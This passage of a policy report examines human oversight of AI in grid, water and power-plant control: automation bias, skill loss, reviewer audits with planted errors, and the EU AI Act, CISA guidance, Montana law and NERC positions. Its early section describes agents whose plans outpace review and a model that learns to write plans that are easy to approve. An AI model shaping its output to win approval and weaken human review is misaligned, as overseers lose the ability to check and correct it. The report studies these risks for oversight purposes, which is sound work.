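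Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps with little human direction. Agents produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and they ask for approval so often that people stop paying attention. The people approving also do less of the underlying work and gradually lose the ability to judge it. If developers then train the model on those approvals, it may learn to write plans that are easy to approve, which weakens the review further. This is a position paper, and its evidence about agents comes largely from software development and everyday chatbot use, including developers' own accounts of their boredom, so applying it to a control room requires extrapolation.

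Colonoscopy provides a more direct test of skill loss. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but something else may have changed at the same time. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) also warned against blaming AI alone.

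A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% before, 39.5% during and 36.3% after, but the before and after rates were not distinguishable once adjusted. The trial was too small to exclude a modest loss. It also tested doctors who no longer had the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days and may have become less watchful without losing any ability. Together the two studies make skill loss plausible but far from established.

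The Norwegian result gives some support to the objection, discussed by Mitchell and colleagues, that the effects are modest and people will adapt as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorize, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. Their reasons explain why oversight is harder but don't show how much skill people lose.

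Mitchell and colleagues partly accept another objection, that better explanations and logs would solve the problem, but they doubt that any interface can prevent the fatigue of approving things for hours. The experiment by Chanda and colleagues supports their caution, since citations are a form of transparency and doctors still followed wrong answers that seemed well sourced. A third view is that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on careless approvals would teach a model the wrong lessons. The more immediate difficulty for a deployer is that it would need to know the model's error rate on rare events before it could safely stop checking.

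### Ways to improve review

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people between tasks, and between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, to limit fatigue. They cite no control-room trial of this. But Fallon (2026) notes that moving operators between stations makes alarms harder to manage. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC*, his report on PNNL's training sessions with four utilities, suggests using the same terminology everywhere and linking help files to alarms.

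Regular practice without the AI may not be enough to prevent skill loss. In the Polish study, doctors performed 648 of the 1,382 colonoscopies counted after the AI arrived, or 47%, without it. If the decline was real, doing almost half the work unaided didn't prevent it. Practice may need feedback, such as a comparison with what a second examiner found, or it may protect the ability to take over better than it protects everyday attention. Neither colonoscopy study tested these possibilities.

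Asking for fewer approvals has the clearest numerical case, but the deployer has to choose them well. Suppose only 60 of the 600 recommendations could injure anyone if wrong. If the operator reviews only those, she has 12 minutes for each, and suppose her catch rate rises from 70% to 90%. Dangerous errors that get through then fall from 0.18 to 0.06 a shift. The other 540 commands go out unreviewed with about 5.4 errors among them, so more errors get through in total, and the deployer must be confident that those errors are minor, reversible or blocked by an interlock. The higher catch rate is an assumption, since none of the experiments above varied the number of approvals.

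An independent display lets an operator check a model against something other than its own summary. It could show raw readings from sensors the model doesn't use, before the recommendation appears, so that the operator forms her own view first. The physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues formed their own view first, but convincing citations still led many of them to abandon it. That suggests showing readings first is not enough and the evidence must also be independent. Sánchez proposes that AI has helped most in mammography and colonoscopy because a doctor can easily inspect the spot it flags, but calls this an untested hypothesis. There is some evidence that experts can judge when to trust a model. In an experiment described by PNNL (2023), an algorithm that classified 124 grid events was right 85% of the time, and confidence scores made with human help were markedly better than its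 own.

A deployer can also measure how often its reviewers catch errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the recommendations and counting how many the reviewer refuses. Planting five errors a shift for 20 shifts gives 100 trials, enough to estimate a 70% catch rate to within about nine percentage points. The software must keep the planted commands from reaching the equipment even if the reviewer approves them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that managers could misuse the scores to punish individuals, and a reviewer who fears this will probably start refusing anything that looks odd. The deployer therefore has to count wrongly refused recommendations as well as missed errors.

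## Rules that apply across sectors

Deployers mostly decide whether to cap a model's setpoints or have a person approve its commands. Some answer to specialized regulators, such as those for medical devices or grid reliability. Fewer rules apply across sectors, and they are newer: guidance from cybersecurity agencies, the EU's AI Act, a Montana law and a document that NIST is planning. None of them makes a simple distinction between AI that recommends and AI that acts.

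### The December 2025 guidance on operational technology

CISA and ASD's ACSC published guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) on December 3, 2025, with partner agencies from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies advise operators to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop", both for safety and because an AI system may respond too slowly for the process it runs. They also warn that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

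The agencies write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because the models can produce plausible but false information. By "safety" the agencies mean keeping a physical process from harming people or property. The warning therefore covers a language model that decides when to shut down a boiler, but not one that drafts the maintenance schedule.

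The agencies prefer pushing data out of the operational technology (OT) network to giving the AI system standing access to it, which in effect favors advisory systems. They also call for fallback thresholds but suggest no numbers, so a water utility would have to decide whether to switch the model off after one bad pressure forecast or after ten.

All of this is voluntary, and it leaves considerable room for AI to act. The agencies say "limit" rather than "prohibit", set no maximum, and list load balancing by local controllers among the typical uses of AI. They also plan for AI that updates control logic while the plant is running, and suggest requiring a person to step in when triggered by a safety threshold, another sensor's reading or a change in the equipment's state. For example, a utility could let a model vary a pump's speed freely but require approval when the model wants to stop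 the pump or when two pressure gauges give conflicting readings. In its press release, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025), one of the partners, recommends a human in the loop for "critical decisions". This recommendation is narrower and leaves the deployer to decide which decisions are critical.

### Safety components under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest requirements apply to AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that companies may still sell and use these systems if they meet the Act's requirements. In infrastructure, an AI system is high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

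The Commission's draft adds the condition that the deployer must be a "critical entity" that its government has designated under a separate directive, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). The same software could then be high-risk at a large water company and unregulated at a smaller one. Patient care and building ventilation are not on the list, but AI used there can still be high-risk under product law, including medical device law.

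The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and set the current definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure or malfunction may endanger them, whatever its purpose.

Neither test depends on whether the AI system acts or only advises. The European Commission states in its draft that human involvement does not affect whether a system's purpose falls within the high-risk list. A provider can claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, but adding a person to approve the output is not enough to qualify. The draft's examples of safety components include an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network, which operates no equipment, and an AI system that controls fire alarms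 in a cloud computing center.

The draft's examples for electricity are harder to reconcile. An AI system that spots anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution or shutdowns is high-risk. One that spots anomalies in grid data for an operator to check is not, because it only adds information to the operator's decision. A third system, which warns the control center of a coming outage, is also not high-risk, partly because it does not act on its own. The first two descriptions could fit the same software, and the reasoning for the last two relies on the human's role, which the general part of the draft treats as irrelevant.

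The guidelines may change before the Commission adopts them. It published the draft on May 19, 2026, before the Omnibus was final, and took comments until June 23. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission notes in the companion volume on general principles, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026).

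### Is an AI that adjusts a pump for efficiency a safety component?

Suppose a designated water company buys a model that varies a pump's speed to save electricity. The model is meant to cut costs, so its purpose doesn't make it a safety component. The Omnibus also added a paragraph that excludes AI used solely for such things as performance optimization, automation or convenience. But the next paragraph overrides that exclusion and makes an AI system a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

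Whether the model is a safety component therefore depends on what happens when it makes a mistake. If it slows the pump too far, pressure in the mains falls, dirty groundwater can seep in through leaks, and fire hydrants may run short. If a conventional controller reliably starts a second pump before that happens, the mistake wastes some electricity but endangers nobody, and the model is probably not a safety component. If the model is the only thing keeping the pressure up, it probably is one, even if the supplier sells it as an energy saver.

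This reading assumes that other safeguards count when judging whether a failure "would endanger" anyone. The Omnibus doesn't state this explicitly, but the Commission's draft examples support it. In those examples, a maintenance-prediction tool for gas pipelines is not high-risk because existing safety systems keep working independently, and a demand forecaster for the grid is not high-risk because other systems handle the core safety functions.

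The pump model could arguably be left out altogether. According to McCann FitzGerald's summary, the draft excludes systems that optimize performance, efficiency or cost and have no direct protective function. That would exempt the model even if there were no second pump as a backup. But such a broad exclusion is hard to reconcile with the override in the Omnibus, which is law, unlike the draft. A company that relies on the exclusion would be taking a legal risk as well as an engineering one.

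On either view, an AI system that runs a pump by itself can fall outside the high-risk rules while a sensor that only reports pressure falls under them. This makes sense because an operator or an interlock may depend on the sensor, whereas a well-protected pump can tolerate poor control. A deployer therefore can't tell from a system's legal class whether the system controls equipment.

If the company starts using the same model to warn of burst pipes, the model is no longer "solely" an optimizer. Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer that changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's legal duties. Splitting the work among several models doesn't avoid this, because the European Commission would treat linked components, including AI agents that coordinate their actions, as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

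### Human oversight and the deployer's duties

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state, which for a city's water pumps can't simply mean switching them off.

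Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The exception is certain systems that identify people from biometric data, where two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. In a pumping station or substation, oversight by a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can step in, can therefore satisfy the Article, provided that person has time to intervene.

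The article also requires the system to enable its overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but the trial with trained physicians in Pakistan suggests that awareness may not be enough.

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend it if following the instructions may still create a risk, and report serious incidents. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months and tell workers before introducing a high-risk system at their workplace. Requiring that overseers have authority addresses a weakness of human review, which is that reviewers fear being blamed for refusing a recommendation. But neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a utility could formally comply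 with an operator who approves nearly everything.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The Omnibus left Articles 14 and 26 as they were but postponed both, along with the other main duties for high-risk systems.

| Date | What applies from then |
| --- | --- |
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices; duties on staff's AI literacy |
| August 2, 2026 | Most of the rest of the Act, including transparency duties |
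| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, including safety components in water, gas, heating, electricity and critical digital infrastructure |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices |

The first group of high-risk duties was originally due on August 2, 2026, and the second a year later. Machinery, which includes many pumps and fans, is now regulated separately. The Commission has to add equivalent requirements for AI safety components to the machinery rules, and these should apply by August 2, 2028.

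Lawmakers blamed the delay partly on a lack of technical standards that companies could follow to show they comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its researchers updated in October 2026. By then the bodies had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

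Until December 2027, the AI Act does little to limit what an AI model may do to a pump or breaker. Its bans concern practices such as social scoring. Its transparency duties, which the law firm Garrigues confirms took effect on August 2, 2026, mainly concern chatbots and synthetic content. Deployers must help their staff develop AI literacy, but the Omnibus also softened this duty, so they no longer have to guarantee any level of knowledge. Ordinary product-safety law, workplace law and the rules of each sector continue to apply.

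Many existing systems will be exempt for longer. If a high-risk system is on the market before the relevant date, the new duties apply only once its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so a utility could buy another unit in 2029 without triggering the new duties, provided the design is the same and at least one unit was lawfully on the market in time. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. The exemption gives suppliers a reason to release products before December 2027 and then keep the design unchanged, which is difficult with learned models that need retraining as the plant changes. Disputes over how much retraining counts as a significant design change may become expensive.

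### Montana's Right to Compute Act

In 2025, the US state of Montana passed a law on AI that controls critical infrastructure. As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) would have required deployers to be able to disable an AI system's control and return the facility to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". Deployers would also have had to test a plan for running the facility without the AI and review it every year.

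The final version of Senate Bill No. 212 contained neither duty. A Senate committee amendment, requested by the bill's sponsor, Daniel Zolnikov, replaced "shutdown capabilities" in the title with "a risk management policy". The governor signed the bill on April 16, 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025).

Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), a deployer must develop a reasonable risk management policy "after deploying the system". The deployer must consider NIST's AI risk management framework or another recognized one when writing the policy, but a plan written to meet federal requirements is enough. The act sets no deadline for the policy, no requirement to test it, and no penalty for failing to write one.

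It is also unclear which systems the act covers. The duty applies only to "critical" AI, meaning a system that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, but the act never defines "consequential decision". Colorado's 2024 AI act used the same phrase for decisions about individuals, such as those on jobs, loans and housing. If a Montana court read the phrase that way, the act might not cover a model that opens floodgates. The act also excludes tools that give information or recommendations in natural language under a suitable use policy, so a chatbot that advises control-room staff would probably be exempt.

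The act may make a later shutdown rule harder to pass. State and local restrictions on the private use of computing must now be necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The original bill listed the ability to shut down AI-controlled facilities and return them to human control as an example of such an interest. The final act lists having a risk management policy instead. The list is not exhaustive, so a county that wanted to require an off switch at a privately owned water plant could still argue that public safety justifies it. But the county could not cite shutdown as an interest listed in the act, which would have been its best argument.

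### NIST's planned profile

NIST's AI risk management framework is voluntary and general. In April 2026 the agency announced a version for critical infrastructure. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) describes this version as a guide to risk management practices for operators and a way for them to tell suppliers what they need. The note is an outline and an invitation to contribute, and it contains no requirements that a deployer could apply yet.

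The note's examples suggest that NIST doesn't intend to confine AI to advice. They include robots with conventional fail-safe controllers, agents that respond to cyberattacks on their own within tested limits, and optimizers that alert supervisors as their performance degrades. The note mentions a human in the loop only for systems that monitor compliance and risk. The finished profile could have some legal weight in Montana, where deployers have to consider a recognized framework but not necessarily follow its recommendations.

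### What is forbidden, required or only advised

None of these rules completely bans deployers from letting AI operate equipment. The AI Act comes closest, because from December 2027 it will bar new high-risk safety components that people can't effectively oversee. It also requires providers to manage risks and prepare documentation, and deployers to assign trained overseers, monitor the system and keep logs. Montana requires only a written policy. The OT guidance and NIST's framework are advisory.

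Deployers are therefore free to ignore the most specific advice on keeping a human in the loop, but it can become binding if a sector's regulator adopts it or a customer writes it into a contract.

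## Electricity and water utilities

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is the body that could turn advice about keeping a human in the loop into a rule for electricity in North America. It writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, which US companies must follow once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. A rule that a person must approve every action would be unworkable, because the grid depended on machines that act without human approval long before it used learned models.

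### What already acts without approval

A grid has to match supply to demand from second to second, and its frequency shows how well it is doing so. The target in North America is 60 hertz. When a power station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency falls. In the first moments the rate is roughly

fall in hertz per second = (missing power ÷ total power) × 60 ÷ (2 × *H*)

where *H* is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply the whole load. If a grid running at 50,000 megawatts loses 5,000 and *H* is 4 seconds, the frequency falls by 0.75 hertz per second. It reaches 59.5 hertz in two thirds of a second.

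At about that point, relays in substations start disconnecting customers in blocks until demand fits the remaining supply. Engineers call this underfrequency load shedding. It is one of the most drastic actions utilities automate, because it deliberately blacks out some neighborhoods to save the rest of the grid. The relays have to act faster than an operator could read the alarm.

Generation control corrects smaller imbalances. Software in the control center repeatedly calculates what engineers call the area control error:

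*ACE* = (actual exports − scheduled exports) − 10 × *B* × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

Here *B* is a negative number, in megawatts per tenth of a hertz, that sets how much the area should help support the frequency. Suppose *B* is −100, the frequency is 59.98 hertz, and an area that should export 500 megawatts exports only 470. The error is −30 − 20, or −50 megawatts, so the software raises the setpoints of power stations until they make up the missing 50 megawatts, without anyone approving the individual changes.

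Many utilities use software that isolates faults on local lines. Say a tree falls on a line that serves 3,000 homes in three sections of 1,000. The substation breaker opens and all 3,000 lose power. Sensors show that the fault current passed the first switch but not the second, so the tree must be in the middle section. The software opens the switches on both sides of that section, recloses the breaker to restore the first section, and connects the third to a neighboring line. Only the middle 1,000 homes have to wait for a crew. Before connecting the third section, the software has to check that the neighboring line can carry the extra load. The utility also needs a reliable way to block the software wherever crews are working.

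| Automatic function | What triggers it | Typical speed | What operators do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protective relay | Current above a set limit | Fraction of a second | Find the cause and restore service |
| Underfrequency load shedding | Frequency below a set value | Fraction of a second | Decide when to reconnect customers |
| Generation control | Area control error | Every few seconds | Set schedules, take a power station off automatic control |
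| Fault isolation | Fault on a local line | Seconds to minutes | Block it for repair work, take over if it fails |

NERC's standard PER-003 requires grid companies to staff their real-time control positions with operators who hold a NERC certificate. These operators decide whether a line can go out of service for maintenance, call on reserves, and order customers disconnected when a shortage develops too slowly to trigger automatic relays. They make these decisions over minutes or hours, and most AI tools now reaching control rooms are meant to help with them.

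Researchers have also tried learned models in the fast layer. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory report on power transmission and distribution, describes studies of deep reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for generation control, battery dispatch and switching. PNNL has worked on HADREC, a system that applies this technique to real-time emergency control. A learned controller might black out fewer homes than fixed blocks do by choosing more carefully which ones to disconnect. But real emergencies are too rare to learn from, so the model has to train on a simulated grid, and the report notes that getting good grid models is itself a problem.

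### NERC's position on AI in the control room

NERC said in a November 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations that operators should have the final input on actions that AI generates. According to a summary by the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, the paper came as the bulk power system was growing more complex and many new AI products were entering the market.

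Having the final input could mean that the operator must approve each action (in the loop) or only monitors the system and can intervene (on the loop). This wording comes from a white paper, not a standard, so NERC auditors don't have to decide which reading is right.

Grid regulators have written rules about AI mainly as a customer for electricity. In July 2026, FERC directed NERC to prepare mandatory reliability standards for data centers and other computing loads (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). NERC submitted a proposal in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The regulators are concerned that large computing loads can drop off the grid suddenly. These rules don't address what a model may do inside a control room. Stewart and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that no widespread regulation covered AI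 in the electric sector, and they expected standards to keep falling behind adoption.

Regional grid operators have been fairly cautious about AI. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper on AI trials at the company that runs the grid in much of the eastern US, concludes that the technology's potential is enormous but will take time to realize. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence by Electric Utilities* (Slate, Parisot and colleagues, 2024) called that potential largely untapped. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes systems that can give its operators real-time recommendations so that they decide faster. The paper presents this advisory role as something the technology can do, which is weaker evidence than a description of a tool in service.

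### What named deployments may do

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which manages most of that state's grid, was piloting an AI assistant called OATI Genie in 2025. According to Stewart and colleagues, operators have to work out how each outage affects the grid by reading large amounts of structured data and free-form outage reports, often under time pressure. Genie helps with this reading, so it only informs operators, which is the lowest of the four permission levels. If it misses a sentence in a report, though, an operator could still approve maintenance on a line that the grid needs. AI at CAISO starts with documents partly because a regional operator doesn't own the lines it manages, and its staff mostly tell the owners what to switch.

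eGridGPT, a language model for grid operators, comes from the US national laboratory formerly called NREL and now NLR. It is a research project that supports operators' decisions, so it sits at the levels of informing and recommending. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides, lists qualities that keep high-risk organizations reliable. Among them are reluctance to simplify and a deep understanding of how the system is performing at the moment. A language model that turns a thousand readings into two paragraphs could work against both, unless the operator still looks at the readings.

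Forecasting is a more common use. Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned power and water utility, is adopting a Google weather model to predict demand, according to *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of articles from the trade publication Utility Dive. The utility's chief financial officer said that a one-degree change in the forecast can shift demand by about 100 megawatts, and that a shortfall could cost up to $100,000 an hour in emergency power. The model only provides forecasts, but the utility buys electricity based on them. If several neighboring utilities relied on the same model and it underestimated the cold on a freezing night, they could all run short at once, and there might be no emergency power left to buy.

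Santee Cooper also plans to use AI agents to "execute multi-step processes autonomously" while people remain accountable. It declined to tell Utility Dive which processes, so outsiders can't know what the agents will act on. It may well be office work, since the examples Santee Cooper gave concern financial planning and drafting.

Stewart and colleagues cite Entergy Louisiana as a success of closed-loop control. A model there uses smart-meter data to predict which distribution transformers are about to fail, so that crews can replace them first. Stewart and colleagues report that the system has prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 minutes of outage by automatically rerouting power and isolating problems.

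This evidence is weaker than it looks. Replacing a transformer takes a crew, so that part of the system only recommends. Conventional automation already reroutes power and isolates faults, and the report doesn't establish that the learned model operates any switches. The figures work out to about 90 minutes per prevented outage, which is plausible for a local failure. But utilities often add up outage minutes across customers, and if Entergy did so here, the average prevented outage would have amounted to one home losing power for 90 minutes. The count of prevented outages also depends on an estimate of how many of the replaced transformers would have failed.

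Wildfire protection might be a clearer case of a model that acts. Stewart and colleagues write that utilities in places like California use sensors and AI to spot dangerous conditions near power lines, and that a system can trigger a line's disconnection when it detects a high risk. They don't name a utility that has allowed this without human approval.

Emerald AI, a software company, works between utilities and data centers. When a utility asks for a reduction in demand, the software turns the request into changes in computing, cooling, batteries and backup generation. The company's head of product told Utility Dive that it "does not directly control utility or data center operations" and that utilities keep full authority over dispatch. The two sides agree on limits beforehand. The utility defines how large a reduction it may request, how often, for how long and with how much notice, and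 the data center sets minimum operating levels that protect its critical work. If this description, which comes entirely from the company, is accurate, a person approves the terms and perhaps the request but not each adjustment that follows.

| System | Highest permission level | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OATI Genie at CAISO | Informs | Pilot described by a national laboratory |
| Google weather model at Santee Cooper | Informs | Utility's statement |
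| eGridGPT | Recommends | Research project |
| GridOptions at TenneT | Recommends | Documented deployment |
| Entergy Louisiana's meter analysis | Recommends replacements; possibly acts on switches | Second-hand report |
| Emerald AI | Acts within limits agreed in advance | Vendor's statement |
| AI agents at Santee Cooper | Acts, on undisclosed tasks | Utility's statement of its plans |

No entry in the table documents a learned model opening a high-voltage breaker by itself. A utility that allowed this would have good security reasons not to disclose it, so the table can't show that it never happens.

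### Why some uses are riskier than others

Stewart and colleagues propose that utilities judge AI by the consequences of failure rather than by the technology. They suggest that automatic protection may need a hybrid design with a fallback and manual operation, because a wrong action can damage equipment or endanger people, while energy reports for customers can be more automated. They sort grid uses into detection, prediction, control and optimization, and business tasks, each with its own risks.

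Detection looks harmless because the model only raises an alarm, but wildfire detection shows how quickly that changes once the alarm is wired to a switch. Disconnecting a line isn't a safe default, since it can stop home medical equipment and the pumps that firefighters need. If *p* is the probability that the line will start a fire, *F* the harm from the fire and *C* the harm from the outage, disconnecting is worthwhile when

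*p* > *C* ÷ *F*

If a fire would do 1,000 times as much harm as the outage, the utility should disconnect the line once the probability of a fire reaches 0.1%. Near that threshold, 999 of every 1,000 disconnections will turn out to be unnecessary. An operator who has to approve each one will see repeated false alarms and is likely to stop taking them seriously. But if the model can act alone, it can black out a town over a one-in-a-thousand chance of fire. A utility can make this choice less drastic by starting with a milder response, such as making the line's protection more sensitive, which Stewart and colleagues also mention as an option.

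A utility can use a fast model to propose grid settings without relying on the model to be right. Grid operators regularly solve a problem called optimal power flow, which finds the cheapest generator settings that keep every line within its limits. A neural network can learn to approximate the answer much faster than a conventional solver, and a separate physics-based calculation then checks its proposal. If the network ran every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and one proposal in 1,000 would overload a line, about 105 such proposals a year would go out unless they were checked. When a proposal fails the check, the computer rejects it and runs the slower solver instead. Checking a proposed answer takes far less computing than finding the best one, so the utility keeps most of the gain in speed.

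The check is only as reliable as the utility's records of its grid. If the database shows a switch as closed when a crew left it open, the check will apply correct physics to the wrong grid configuration.

Scale also adds risk, because a model that can do little damage in one device can do much more when many devices run it. The meter company Itron is putting Nvidia processors into its platform, which supports more than 13 million devices at the edges of the grid, and it suggests uses such as adjusting voltage and detecting faults locally. If 200,000 home batteries of 5 kilowatts each ran the same model and a bad update made them all start charging at once, demand would jump by 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A limit on each battery wouldn't prevent this, because each would be working within its limit. The utility would need to cap how much the whole group's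 demand can change in a minute, or install updates in small batches.

How a utility acquires AI also affects whether it can impose such limits. Large utilities can build models or test several in their own labs. Small ones usually buy a finished product and, as Stewart and colleagues observe, often lack the bargaining power to have it changed. They may still adopt it because they don't want to miss the savings. Small utilities also face lighter regulation, so they may have more freedom than large ones to let a model act, even though they are less able to examine it.

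Stewart and colleagues devote a section to the consequences of not deploying AI, and they argue that large computing loads are making the grid harder for people to follow unaided. They also warn that relying on AI could leave people without an understanding of the grid, but they don't conclude that utilities should avoid it. Both the argument and the warning are plausible, though the first supports using AI and the second supports limiting reliance on it.

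### What regulators can find out

On September 17, 2026, the New York Public Service Commission opened an inquiry into how gas, water and electric utilities use AI (Walton, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, 2026). Utilities must report twice a year, and the first reports were due in 60 days, or about November 16. They must also identify the kind of model, such as classical machine learning or generative AI (The News International, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*, 2026).

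The order requires "a complete inventory" of each utility's AI uses, along with its AI policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with accepted frameworks for governing AI. The order defines AI as including machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, so the inventory must include systems that only advise. The commission listed hallucinations, misconfiguration and cyberattacks among its concerns and acknowledged that the extent of AI use in the state's utilities "remains unclear", according to Utility Dive.

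None of the uses known so far requires a model to operate equipment. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) mentions inspections, outage modeling and customer service. The New York Power Authority has analyzed drone images to manage trees near its lines, and National Grid has used GridCARE to free up connection capacity for large customers. The inventories could reveal more, but an entry such as "machine learning, outage management" could describe either a model that predicts outages or one that switches lines. The commission would learn much more if it also asked which commands each system can send and whether a person has to approve them.

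Arizona's utility regulator is asking similar questions about planning, forecasting, storm response and equipment purchases. EEPower's *Arizona's AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need to Prove* argues that the hard part is the engineering problem of showing what a utility's AI does, how the utility logs it, and who is accountable when something goes wrong.

An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) said that few utilities would be able to work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what actions it had taken and why. Wilden reports that wider use is being held back by outputs that nobody can audit or that vary in quality. If so, poor records are limiting what AI is permitted to do, though nobody designed them for that purpose. That limit would disappear as soon as vendors supplied better logs, even if the models were no safer.

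An article in Utility Dive gives an example from network security, where NERC's critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards require utilities to document what they do. A monitoring system flags 10,000 events a day, and an AI tool reduces them to 500 for people to examine. The tool has no permission to operate anything, but its filtering determines which events the staff see. An auditor may ask why it dismissed the other 9,500, which add up to almost 3.5 million dismissals a year. If one in 10,000 dismissed events is a real intrusion, the tool discards about one intrusion a day. A reviewer who rechecks 100 randomly chosen dismissals each day will find one roughly every 100 days.

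Records can also miss a change in the model itself. NERC's standard CIP-010 requires utilities to keep a baseline of how certain systems are configured and to track changes to it. In *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a post from the security consultancy AMPYX CYBER, Keirsten Brager warns that a vendor can update a model and alter the tool's behavior without changing that baseline. The utility's records would then be in order, but its operators would be getting advice from a model that nobody there had tested. If the vendor announces updates, the utility can guard against this by rerunning a fixed set of past cases after each one and comparing the answers.

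### Power plants

Nuclear plants have the strictest rule about who may operate equipment. Section 50.54 of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations bars plant owners from letting anyone except a licensed operator manipulate a reactor's controls. Other equipment that can affect the reactor's power may run only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. The rule dates from long before learned models and concerns people's licenses, but an owner who wanted a model to raise and lower a reactor's power would have to explain how this complied.

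By contrast, the protection system shuts down the reactor automatically, without human approval, because a needless shutdown does far less harm than a missed one. As a rough guide, a needless shutdown is usually the less harmful mistake for learned models too, though it still does some harm, as the three nuclear regulators' example of extra turbine trips shows. The commission's AI plan includes a "fully autonomous" level for classifying future proposals, but this does not authorize anyone to operate at that level.

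Owners of gas and coal plants have more freedom to decide what a model may control, because these plants have no licensing rule like the one for reactor controls, and NERC's certification requirement applies to grid control rooms. A typical use would be adjusting the air supply to a boiler. Extra air carries heat up the chimney, so reducing it saves fuel. With too little air, the fuel burns incompletely and can leave carbon monoxide or an explosive mixture in the furnace. The owner can let the model set the air supply above a fixed minimum and keep the flame detectors and fuel shutoff on a separate system that the model can't access. The minimum has to allow for a faulty oxygen sensor, since a sensor that reads too high would lead the model to cut the air further.

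### Water

Water companies, like other deployers, seldom publish what they allow a model to control. The main processes a model might control are aeration, pumping and chemical dosing, which differ considerably in how quickly a mistake affects people. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

In wastewater treatment, bacteria need oxygen to break down the waste. The blowers that supply it are often the plant's largest user of electricity, so a model that predicts the incoming load and lowers the oxygen setpoint at quiet times can save money. If the model lowers it too far, the plant may discharge ammonia into a river, which can kill fish and violate the plant's permit. Treatment worsens over hours, however, so staff have time to notice. A minimum oxygen level and a return to a fixed setpoint would contain most errors, but both depend on an oxygen probe that sits in sewage and gets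 dirty. An ammonia sensor downstream would reveal a false reading.

A water company can save money by filling its tanks when electricity is cheap. Suppose a tank holds 4,000 cubic meters, the town uses 500 an hour, and the company must keep 1,500 in reserve for fires and breakdowns. Operators used to keep about 3,500 in the tank. A model that waits for cheap power lets it fall to 1,500 before refilling. This breaks no limit, but if the pumps fail at that moment, the town has three hours of water instead of seven. The company may find that acceptable, but it should make that choice deliberately, and it might raise the reserve on days when a storm threatens the power supply.

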